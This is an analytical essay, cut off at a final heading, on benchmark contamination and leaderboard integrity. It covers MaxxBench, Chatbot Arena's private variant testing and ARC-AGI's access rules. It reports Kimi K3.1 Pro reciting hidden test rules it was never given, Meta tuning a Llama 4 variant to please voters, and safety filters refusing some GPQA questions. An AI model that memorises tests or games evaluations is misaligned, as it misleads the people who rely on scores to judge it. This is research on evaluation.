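No one has published a new test set matched as carefully as GSM1k for the coding benchmarks that now dominate leaderboards. The nearest equivalent is MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from the public benchmark DeepSWE. A model that has learned the particular tasks, rather than how to program, should struggle with these small changes. The replication in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used the same harness for both versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5%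 on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%.

DeepSWE had been public for only about half a year. According to *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, DeepSWE's makers wrote all 113 tasks from scratch, so the solutions could not have been online when the benchmark was released. But the 13- and 16-point drops are weaker evidence of overfitting than they appear. The changed tasks may be harder, and the replication had no human solvers to check this. With 89 tasks, the drops are only about two to two and a half standard errors if the two versions are treated as independent samples. Kimi also stayed ahead of DeepSeek, although its lead shrank from 8 points to 5.5.

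A second experiment avoids the problem of matching difficulty, because a harder test could not make a model recite rules that nobody gave it. Terminal-Bench 4.0 grades an agent's work on a computer with tests that the agent does not see. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four of the ranges that the hidden tests check. Across 66 tasks, the same prompt led K3.1 Pro to give at least one such unstated rule on 34, compared with 6 for the earlier Kimi K3. While solving tasks, K3.1 Pro mentioned an unstated rule on 9 of 63 and K3 on 1. An automatic judge counted these from one attempt per task, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

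Scores can also fall because the old grading was wrong. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), researchers wrote stricter checks for 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The top five agents' scores fell by an average of 14.56 points, and all of the top 30 changed rank. The leader dropped to fifth and the third-placed agent to eighth. Some of this reshuffling was to be expected, since Xu and colleagues found that the leading 13 entries were too close to rank reliably. The fall in scores is more serious because it means that the original checks had accepted many faulty solutions, which outsiders could discover only because the tasks were public.

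New tests can also show differences between models that scored similarly on an old one. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models were within about 30 points of each other on SWE-Bench Pro, a public coding test, but spread over 70 points on DeepSWE. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on the first and zero on the second. VentureBeat suggests that the older test may have been contaminated as well as easier. GSM1k's checks were designed to distinguish contamination from a difference in difficulty, but this comparison cannot do so because DeepSWE's makers did not design it to match SWE-Bench Pro.

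### Why a hidden test can still fill up

Organisers sometimes hide a test in the hope that it will stay useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested this hope on 60 text benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models reliably and those models are near the highest score anyone has reached. Their index takes the top score s₁ and the fifth-highest score s₅ on a test of n questions:

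error in a score s = √( s(1 − s) / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / (combined error of the two scores)

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index runs from 0, when the top five models' scores are far apart, to 1, when they are equal. The error formula is the usual standard error with √n in place of n, which stops a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. If the best model scores 92% on 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%, the combined error is 7.5 points. R, the lead divided by that error, is 0.53, and the index is 0.75, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation. With the usual standard error, the 4-point lead would be three times the error and the index would be almost zero.

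The headline result, that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, therefore depends heavily on the choice of √n. When Akhtar and colleagues used the usual standard error instead, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is thus reasonable for comparing benchmarks but unreliable for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

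Public and private benchmarks had similar levels of saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that hiding the data does not prevent it. Older benchmarks tend to be more saturated (about 43% of those less than two years old were saturated, against 55% of those more than five years old), but the public and private groups were of similar age. A regression that included age, test size, popularity and several other properties also found no reliable effect of privacy. Age and test size had the most consistent effects, though the effect of size is partly built into the index, which divides by an error that shrinks as the test set grows.

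The study included only four private benchmarks, compared with 56 public ones, so it could hardly have detected a moderate benefit from privacy. About half of all the benchmarks were highly saturated. If privacy made no difference, there would be a 7% chance that all four private benchmarks avoided high saturation by luck. On this simple count, even a perfect record for the private benchmarks would not have reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The study does show that privacy does not guarantee a benchmark a long life.

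The larger difficulty is that a test can saturate without overfitting, if models master the task without having seen the questions. Scale AI's revised SWE-Bench Pro may be an example. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or retired 480 of the original 731 tasks and cut off the agents' internet access so that they could not look up the published fixes. The best agents still solved up to 99.4% of the new version's 642 tasks. The test is public, so training on the tasks may have contributed, but agents that could do the work would score near the ceiling anyway.

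Models can also overfit a test that is far from saturated. ERNIE led the next model by about five points until Qin and colleagues removed credit for the leaked questions. A lead like that lowers the saturation index because it spreads the top scores apart, so one contaminated model can make a benchmark look less saturated. Secrecy protects the validity of the scores, which the index does not measure, so Akhtar and colleagues' result is no reason to publish the answers.

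A plateau can have several causes at once. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites contamination and flawed checks that distorted the measure of progress as reasons for dropping a benchmark the company had helped create. Akhtar and colleagues use this case to warn that a plateau may reflect faults in the test rather than the limits of the models. They recommend larger tests, regular replacement of questions, published error ranges and a rule set in advance for retiring a benchmark.

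### A simulated market for benchmarks

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market that runs the same benchmarks once in public and once in private, which no real market has done. The simulation includes six AI companies, a benchmark organiser, news media, a regulator, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers, and it runs for 40 monthly rounds. Each company has six abilities, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge, and a benchmark score is a weighted sum of those abilities plus noise. Companies do not know the weights, but they learn about them from their scores and invest accordingly.

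Customer satisfaction depends on the companies' real abilities, weighted by what each group of customers needs. The main result is the gap between a benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark matches best. A positive gap means that the score is higher than those customers' satisfaction.

Dave and colleagues simulated five conditions across 13 benchmarks: all public; mixed, with eight public, three partly private and two private; mostly private; all private; and a control that reported scores privately but changed nothing else. In the simulation, "private" means that scores on the secret questions depend on a slightly different mix of abilities from scores on the public ones. In the all-private condition, the target similarity between the two sets of ability weights was 0.85, where 1 means identical. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, made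 the decisions of the companies, regulator and funders in 10 runs per condition, and fixed rules made them in another 50.

Moving from all public to all private narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all 10 of the language-model runs. With fixed rules, it also widened slightly on a fourth benchmark. In the control, the gap on each benchmark widened in 40 to 70% of runs, about what chance would produce, so the change in weights caused the pattern.

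An invented example shows how the gap can widen. Suppose a medical benchmark gives 65% of its weight to knowledge and 35% to reasoning, and a company scores 50 on knowledge and 80 on reasoning. Its public score is 60.5. If the private questions shift ten points of weight from knowledge to reasoning, the score rises to 63.5, even though the same product is no more useful to doctors. In the simulation, companies had invested heavily in reasoning because the other benchmarks rewarded it, so a private clinical test happened to reward the wrong skill.

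The result follows closely from the way Dave and colleagues defined privacy. They did not model leaked questions separately, but used a change in weights to stand in for contamination, teaching to the test and differences in how organisers write secret questions. In the runs with fixed rules, the change in scoring accounted for 93 to 96% of the effect and the companies' behaviour barely changed, so the simulation gives little evidence about how secrecy alters what companies build. The result also depends on which customers are counted. When they measured the gap only for customers who care most about safety, it switched between widening and shrinking on four of the 13 benchmarks. The lesson for organisers is that a private set has to test the same skills as the public one, which they can check by comparing models that could not have seen either.

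### Rankings and scores

The studies of image and reading models agree that model rankings carry over better than scores. This is Hardt's main defence of benchmarks, which Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him as calling "the mistake that made machine learning". In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks and that accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets. His best example is ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that researchers made as different from ImageNet as they could while keeping its size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

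ImageNot, however, compared designs that all learned from the same data, whereas buyers of language models compare finished products whose developers chose their training data in private. The formula with skill and difficulty explains why a harder test doesn't change the ranking, but it has no term for a model that has seen the answers. *CoEval* (2026) trained a very small model to memorise 200 public science questions. It scored 100% on them, while the much stronger GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini 81%. With so few questions, a 7-point lead is only a little more than one standard error, so GPT-4o mini's lead is uncertain, but the small model's drop is clear. The reversal of ERNIE's lead shows the same effect in models that companies have released.

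Rankings are therefore more durable than scores when all the models have had similar exposure to the test, but much less durable when exposure varies. Even with similar exposure, only the broad order is likely to last. The audit of the Open LLM Leaderboard found that neighbouring places are often a matter of luck, and a new test can easily swap them. Leaderboards are even less help in judging whether a model is good enough for a job, since ImageNet scores fell by more than 10 points on images that most people would have thought equivalent.

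The evidence conflicts most on which restrictions are justified. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet remained useful for years without submission limits, and the Kaggle contests withstood tens of thousands of submissions, so strict limits on honest entrants seem to add little protection when the test set is large. Withholding the questions seems more useful for language models, given the drops in scores on GSM1k and the hidden rules that Kimi K3.1 Pro reproduced. Loosening restrictions is riskier for small tests, because the theory's worst cases and the Kaggle failures both come from small numbers of examples.

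All these comparisons also depend on which models researchers could obtain. Recht and colleagues used models with published code, and Miller and colleagues used models that developers had already submitted to SQuAD. The Kaggle data unusually include losing submissions, but not the versions that teams tried on their own computers and never submitted. The finding that rankings replicate therefore applies to models that had already received a score. A model that an entrant didn't submit because of a submission limit might have ranked anywhere, and researchers can't evaluate it on a new test set unless its developer shares it.

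## The audit of Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, lets anyone put a question to two AI models at once and vote for the better answer. The site later became LMArena and then Arena. It has no fixed test questions, so its operators have no answers to withhold. But they let developers test unreleased models under codenames, and they publish scores only for models that reach the public. In 2025, Singh and colleagues, led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, examined how this practice worked and who benefited from it.

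### How votes become a ranking

The user reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, then picks one or declares a tie. The site calls this a battle. A simple count of wins would favour models that met weak opponents, so the operators use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives every model a score R and predicts the chance that model A beats model B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

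A program then finds the scores that best fit all the votes. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of battles, and a 17-point lead means winning 52%. Two models that were never paired can still be compared through opponents they share. Singh and colleagues calculate that the standard error of a score is about 347/√n points after n votes against equally strong opponents, or about 6 points after 3,000 votes.

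Questions on Chatbot Arena repeat more than LMArena (2025) suggests in its May policy, where it argues that a steady supply of new questions from real people avoids the contamination that fixed tests are prone to. Singh and colleagues studied 197,217 single-question conversations that the site sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, about a fifth were repeats or near-repeats, and 7.3% of December's questions came back word for word in January. LMArena removes the most frequent questions, so repeats count for less in the ranking than in this raw data. But a developer who has last month's questions still has a good idea of what users will ask next month.

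### What the auditors collected

The audit covers about 2 million battles, 243 public models and 42 developers. Most of the battle records came from data the operators had published, and a smaller part from data they had given Cohere about its own models. Singh and colleagues also used 14,300 entries from old copies of the leaderboard, dated January 2024 to April 2025.

The operators had removed private tests from all of these records. The team therefore wrote a program that took part in 5,864 battles on the site between January and March 2025. It asked both models who they were and who had trained them, then asked something trivial, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. The site discards votes in battles where a model reveals its identity, so its votes should not have affected the ranking.

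The program found 64 private models that the team could assign to ten organisations. The team could not assign another 14. Meta had 27, Google 10 and Amazon 7. A smaller sample from the site's separate ranking of models that can read images added 16 for Meta, for a total of 43. No private model came from an academic laboratory.

The 27 models were observed, but their link to Meta was inferred from their own answers about their identity. For some the evidence is strong, since a model codenamed "kronus" identified itself as Meta's Llama 73 times. It is weaker for the seven called "unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7", which gave only 18 such answers in total. Developers other than Meta can also build on Llama, and two of Nvidia's private models described themselves as Llama Nemotron. Still, the operators did not dispute the number in their reply and confirmed that they had helped Meta with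 tests before the release of Llama 4.

Singh and colleagues also suggest that large companies had long done heavy private testing. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI on 20 November and regained it with another model the next day. They think this would be unlikely unless the companies were testing several versions in parallel. That is plausible, but their sample begins two months later and does not cover these releases.

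### Unequal data and quiet removals

A developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every question the site sends there. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers had to use public data or ask the site's operators for 20% of their models' battles. The number of battles is therefore a rough measure of how much data each developer could collect.

By this estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Proprietary models received 61.4%, 83 open-weight models 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models (those under the most permissive licences) 8.9%. The gap is partly due to companies entering more proprietary models. On average, each proprietary model received about 0.5% of the data, each open-weight model 0.36% and each fully open-source model 0.22%, so a proprietary model received a little over twice as much as a fully open-source one.

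The site also showed some models far more often than others. On 31 January 2025, a private Google model called "enigma" appeared in 52 of the 152 battles that the team sampled, or 34%. The highest daily figure for any model from the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Both figures are each company's highest from small daily samples, so selection bias inflates them, especially for companies with many models. But chance cannot explain a tenfold difference. Much of it probably came from a rule that gave new models five times the normal weight until they had 3,000 votes, which favours the companies that submit most often. When Cohere tested this with its own models, its share of the questions rose from 5.9% with one private variant to 19.4% with three.

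Models also stopped appearing without notice. Between 3 March and 23 April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten or fewer battles, while the operators' official list of retired models had 47 names. Singh and colleagues describe all 205 as "silently deprecated", but their percentages for each licence type imply that 38 of them were on the official list. The other 167 or so were removed without announcement, and 107 of these were open-weight or open-source. Retirement was common for every licence type, at 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of the others. Announcements differed more, since 36 of the 38 listed models were proprietary.

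The team used a simulation to show why removals could matter. They invented four models with different strengths on two kinds of task and simulated 2,000 battles in which the second kind gradually became more common. Removing one model halfway through changed the final order of the others, because its old results no longer reflected what users were asking. Since the win rates were made up, the simulation shows that distortion is possible but doesn't measure it on the real leaderboard.

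### Publishing the best of several variants

Singh and colleagues' main complaint is that a company could test many variants, see their private scores and release the best one. They had no access to those scores, so they could not check whether Meta or any other company did this. They estimated the effect in two other ways.

The first was a simulation that drew the true scores of a family of variants from a normal distribution around 1,200 points, picked the highest, and averaged the result over 100 runs for each family size. A revised appendix gives a gain of 50 points for 20 variants, although the main text still gives about 100 points for ten. The result depends almost entirely on how much the variants are assumed to differ. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, while 100 points from ten requires about 65.

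A related simulation compared two companies. One had a slightly weaker family of models but could test several and publish the best, while the other could submit only one. The company with the weaker family ranked higher because it could choose which model to publish.

The second was a live trial in March 2025, when Cohere submitted two identical copies of its model Aya-Vision-8B under different codenames, without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Cohere also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which its developers had considered for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. A company that could see both scores would naturally release the higher-scoring version. With only one pair of scores, it is impossible to tell how much of the 38-point gap was luck and how much was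 voters preferring one version.

### Training on Arena data

To find out how much the extra data might help, the team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles (0%, 30% or 70%). They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from the site. The language model GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

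| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The audit's headline gain of 112% is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. If human voters had judged the same way, that increase would be worth about 200 Arena points, far more than the gain from a lucky choice between similar variants. The model's MMLU score did not change, which suggests that it had learned to answer the kind of question Arena users ask without becoming more knowledgeable.

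This was a real experiment, but it used a small model that did badly at the start. A larger model that already handles such questions well would probably gain less. Singh and colleagues expect the opposite, because some companies could have five to ten times as much Arena data as the experiment used. They also think companies probably exploit the data, but they have no direct evidence of it. A company could also benefit without training on the questions, for example by using them to decide what other data to buy.

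### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025, and its model Maverick immediately ranked second on Chatbot Arena. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were puzzled because they did not find it better than lower-ranked models. The ranked entry was a different model from the one Meta had released. It was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and Meta had tuned it to please human judges.

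The operators said in a statement, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the publicly downloadable version and promised to tighten the policy. The press reported that month that the downloadable version ranked around 32nd.

The drop shows how far a company could move up the ranking by tailoring a model to the voters, which private testing also helps it do. It does not measure selection bias, because the two entries were different models. Even an accurate score for the experimental model would have misled anyone who downloaded the other one. The public saw scores for at most two of the 27 private variants.

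### The operators' reply

The operators first responded on the social network X, writing, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that this did not address the main criticism, because a company can choose which model to release after seeing the scores. He asked for a footnote beside each leading model stating how many variants its developer had tested and their scores.

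LMArena's longer answer, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, addresses the claims one at a time. It defends choosing the best variant on the grounds that the site "helps providers identify their best models, and that is a good thing". The operators argue that any large gain has to come from a better model, and they dismiss the simulated 100-point gain as a product of an arbitrarily chosen variance. In their own simulation, which started from real Arena data, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the audit confused luck with real differences between variants, and that luck fades as new votes arrive.

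The audit and the leaderboard's operators give similar estimates of how much a provider can gain by luck. The audit's revised appendix puts this gain at 17.7 points for the top scorer among 50 identical variants, but its formula slightly overstates the average, which is about 14. For 27 identical variants, the average is about 13. The operators are also right that the rest of the simulated gain comes mostly from real differences between variants. If 50 variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, the top scorer will be about 47 points above average, and about 4 of those points are luck.

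Singh and colleagues consider it realistic that variants differ, and their concern goes beyond lucky scores. A company that tests 27 variants finds the one that Arena's voters like most, while a rival that tests one has to guess what they will like. The ranking then partly reflects how much testing each company did. The operators' argument would fully address this concern only if every developer tested about equally often and voters liked the same things that customers need. The Llama 4 episode is a reason to doubt that voters' preferences match customers' needs.

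In the dispute over the identical copies, LMArena gave their scores as 1,069 (±27) and 1,054 (+18/−22) and noted that the error ranges overlap. A gap of 15 to 17 points is about what chance alone would produce with ranges that wide, so the trial does not show a fault in the scoring. It does confirm that a developer gains by submitting the same model twice and keeping the higher score, by about 7 points on average with errors of this size.

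LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It wrote that any developer could submit "as many public and private variants as they would like", subject to capacity, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models before release since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues had found six private Cohere models. They say that the four on the main leaderboard were submitted for the audit's experiments and that Cohere had never tested privately before. These accounts are compatible. The remaining dispute is over whether every developer knew that it could test many variants at once. Singh and colleagues say they learned of this only in conversations with the operators in late 2024, and they infer from the lack of academic entries that others did not know either. But university laboratories may simply have had fewer variants to test.

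The operators rejected the phrase "unstated policy" because on 1 March 2024 they had published rules for testing unreleased models. But in the same reply they promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants. This suggests that the earlier rules covered private testing in general without stating that permission.

Two other disagreements were partly about definitions. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gave 40.9% for all open models. The revised audit reports fully open-source and open-weight models separately, with a combined figure of 38.6%. LMArena also pointed out that the 112% gain was measured on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions scored by an AI judge, not human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results correlate at 98.6% with Arena's rankings. But that correlation was found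 for models trained in the ordinary way, and it could be weaker for a model trained on questions from the same source as ArenaHard's.

Both Cohere and the operators of Chatbot Arena had interests in the audit's outcome. Cohere competes with the companies the audit criticises, and one of its models ranked 19th at the time, according to BetaKit's *Cohere Labs head calls “unreliable” AI leaderboard rankings a “crisis”*. The operators depend on large developers for the unreleased models that attract users. Sara Hooker, the head of Cohere's research laboratory and a co-author of the audit, told BetaKit that it had been "an uncomfortable paper to write" and that the team wanted changes to the site.

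### The rules in late 2026

LMArena made its first changes within a month. In its policy of 27 May 2025, it stated that every developer could test multiple variants, and it announced a public list of retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the published score would be "provisional" until it had 2,000 votes cast after the release. LMArena also promised that from July 2025 it would publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard.

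Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let a developer privately test any number of variants, "subject to our system's constraints". Each variant gets its own codename and normally stays in testing until it has at least 1,000 votes, though the developer may withdraw it sooner. Arena then gives the developer the result privately and removes the model. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score.

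Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit how many variants a developer could test at a time, suggesting three, and to publish every score permanently. Arena has done neither. It tells users on its site that the codenamed models are a way for the public to influence "which models move forward". The audit criticised this selection, and the operators now openly describe it as a purpose of the site.

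The safeguard against lucky scores now covers more models but is less specific. Any model that a developer tested anonymously has a "preliminary" score after release, even if the developer tested ten or fewer variants, until it receives "enough" fresh votes, a number the page doesn't specify. The effect depends on whether Arena counts the private votes in the final score. If it pools 3,000 private votes with 2,000 fresh ones, three-fifths of the original inflation remains, or about 8 of the 13 points in the case of 27 identical variants. If it discards the private votes, the inflation disappears.

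Other rules seem designed to prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 case. Arena can publish a score before a model's general release if the developer publicly promises to release the model within two weeks and confirms in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena removes the model if the versions differ or if the developer withdraws access within 30 days. These conditions were already in the 30 April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). The page lists written confirmation as a requirement only for developers who use this early route.

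Access to data has changed less. Arena still shares conversations with developers whose unreleased models it tests, to help them improve the models, so a company that tests more variants still collects more data. Every battle must include at least one public model, and up to 80% of battles may include an unreleased one. Public models normally have an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments. Arena reweights the votes so that unequal exposure does not bias the scores, but this does not affect how much data each developer collects.

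According to the page, outsiders will now get "a fraction of the data", which it describes as enough for anyone to audit the leaderboard. The May 2025 promise covered every vote behind the public ranking, enough for outsiders to recalculate it. With only a fraction, they could check the method but perhaps not the published order.

### What an outside audit can establish

This kind of audit can prove that private testing happened and set a minimum on its scale. The team's program collected about 150 battles a day, so 5,864 battles amount to about 39 days of sampling in three months. A private model that appeared in 1% of battles would have had a 22% chance of being missed on any one of those days, and a model tested only on days without sampling would not have appeared in the data. The true number of variants could be well above 27, or slightly below it if one of the models with few answers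 was another developer's Llama-based model.

Anyone can count battles on the old leaderboards, so public records also support conclusions about exposure and retirement. However, Yang and Chen's test of a published lead requires knowing how similar a company's hidden variants were, which cannot be determined from those records.

The auditors could not learn how the private scores affected Meta's choice of model, or how many of the 27 variants were serious candidates. Meta may have released the highest scorer, or it may have chosen a model using its own tests and used Arena to confirm the choice. Arena's operators have the number of variants, the votes and the scores, and the footnote Willison proposed would make these public without revealing any user's questions. Only the developers know what they did with the conversations they received.

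The method may also be hard to repeat. It worked because most private models answered truthfully when the program asked who had trained them. An Amazon model codenamed "raspberry" withheld its maker's name in most answers and gave it in only three. A company could hide its tests by training every variant to withhold the company's name, and then only the operators' records would show who had tested what.

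## Two cases of gated access: ARC-AGI and FrontierMath

Chatbot Arena's operators let a developer collect as many private scores as their system could handle. ARC Prize and Epoch AI, by contrast, choose which models to test on their benchmarks, which are two of the best-known tests with secret questions. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that people can solve without training. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. Both publish enough about their procedures for outsiders to see which models lack a score and, in some cases, why.

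### The three sets of ARC-AGI tasks

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019. Each task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of short games without instructions, so the player must discover the controls and the goal. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

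ARC Prize publishes some tasks for practice and hides the rest in two sets, one semi-private and one private. It sends the semi-private set to companies' servers when it tests their models. Only a few trusted parties can see the private set, which ARC Prize reserves for its yearly contest, where entries run without internet access. ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public evaluation tasks and 100 tasks in each hidden set, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second version. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 public evaluation tasks and 120 semi-private ones, and ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 55 semi-private ones.

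### The admission rules

Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, the foundation selects models at its discretion and can change its criteria at any time. A company that sells access to its models must have revenue of more than $10 million a month. It must also agree to keep no copy of the questions (zero data retention). Each run can cost at most $10,000, and ARC Prize runs each test once instead of averaging several attempts.

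The rationale for the revenue rule is that a company with many paying customers has to build generally useful models, and so has less reason to fit one to a puzzle benchmark. That is plausible, but Meta, one of the world's largest companies, still entered a version of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena that it had tuned to please voters. The threshold also fails to identify small companies that have built good general models.

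ARC Prize warns companies not to use its tests as a development tool, but it sets no numerical limit on how many unreleased versions a company may have tested. It promises to publish an unreleased model's score within 30 days of the model's public release, so the score of a version that is never released may stay unpublished, as on Chatbot Arena. Five AI companies began funding the foundation in 2025, and ARC Prize said then that donations would not affect testing.

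Developers who don't meet the criteria can post scores on a Community Leaderboard. ARC Prize reviews these entries only lightly but may select a few extraordinary ones for verification.

### Accepting a score only if it agrees with another

To get a verified score for a community entry, a team must publish its full code, and the entry must run from a single notebook in under 12 hours. ARC Prize runs the entry on the semi-private tasks and accepts the result only if it is within 10 points of the entry's public-task score on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 points on ARC-AGI-3.

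The rule removes systems that do much better on the public tasks, because they have probably overfitted to those tasks or seen the answers. But neither problem inflates the semi-private score, because the system has not seen the semi-private tasks. In 2024 ARC Prize tested icecuber, the program that won the 2020 contest, and it scored 39% on the public tasks and 17% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize would reject the entry under today's rule, although 17% is a fair measure of what the program can do on new puzzles.

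The 3-point margin on ARC-AGI-2 is also narrow for sets of 120 tasks. If a system can solve 50% of tasks of either kind, each score has a standard error of 4.6 points and the difference between them has a standard error of 6.5 points, so the two scores would fall within 3 points of each other only about 36% of the time. ARC Prize matched the sets for difficulty, which reduces the variation between scores a little, but an honest entry could still easily fail.

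Entries that pass may have inflated scores. Suppose a system can solve only 50% of new tasks, but contamination raises its average public score to 55%. It will pass about 27% of the time, usually because luck has raised its semi-private score or lowered its public one. Its accepted semi-private scores will average about 52.3%. This selection bias comes from the organisers' rule, not the entrant's choice. The rule also makes overfitting hard to study, because the entries with the largest gaps between public and semi-private scores never reach the verified table.

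On ARC-AGI-3, the 15-point margin has no effect on weak systems, because an entry that scores 14% on the public games could score zero on the semi-private ones and still pass.

It is also unclear whether ARC-AGI-3's public or semi-private games are harder. ARC Prize's current policy describes the public games as harder. But its June thread, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), attributes Claude Opus 4.8's scores of 4.9% on the public games and 1.5% on the semi-private ones to the public games being easier. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher on the public games. The answer matters because ARC Prize watches the gap between the sets for signs that the semi-private tasks have leaked.

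### Claude Fable 5 and the missing scores

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and required all users to let the company keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests under that condition, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

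By 22 November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score on ARC-AGI-3. Either Anthropic had exempted the tests from its retention rule or ARC Prize had accepted some other safeguard, but the page does not include an explanation. The entry is dated 9 June, the day the model was released, so a reader in November could not tell from the page that the scores had been missing at launch.

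Epoch AI did score Fable 5 on FrontierMath, where it got 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Two organisers with secret questions thus made opposite decisions about the same model in the same period. Separately, Anthropic's safety filters affected scores by refusing some questions or passing them to the weaker Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93% when Opus answered the refused questions and 56% when refusals counted as failures.

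Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning effort set to "high". There was no time to run the "max" setting as well, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On ARC-AGI-2, "max" scored 2 points more than "high", but that does not show how "max" would have done on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Of the 38 models on the results page on 22 November, 19 had no ARC-AGI-3 score. They included Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 from Anthropic and Gemini 4 Hydrogen from Google. Six companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Nvidia, had no model with a score. ARC Prize marks these gaps with a dash and gives no reason. Some of the unscored models may only have been waiting to be tested, since two were less than two weeks old. Coverage had also improved, from 4 of the 18 models dated before 2 September to 15 of the 20 dated later.

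Models with no ARC-AGI-3 score had a median of 60.4% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 83.9% for the others. All seven models that scored below 50% on ARC-AGI-2 had no ARC-AGI-3 score. An average of the published ARC-AGI-3 scores would therefore overstate the field's performance.

Readers also cannot infer the stronger models' missing scores from their other results. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% and 100%. Opus 5.5 scored 93.3% on ARC-AGI-2, so its ARC-AGI-3 score could be anywhere between 7.8% and 100%.

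People sometimes compare models even when scores are missing. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, an article about ARC-AGI-3, ranks Opus 5 above Fable 5 in its headline, though ARC Prize has published no score for Fable 5 on that test. Willison was more careful when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, noting that Fable, its closest rival, had no published result on the test.

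### Runs that cost more than the cap

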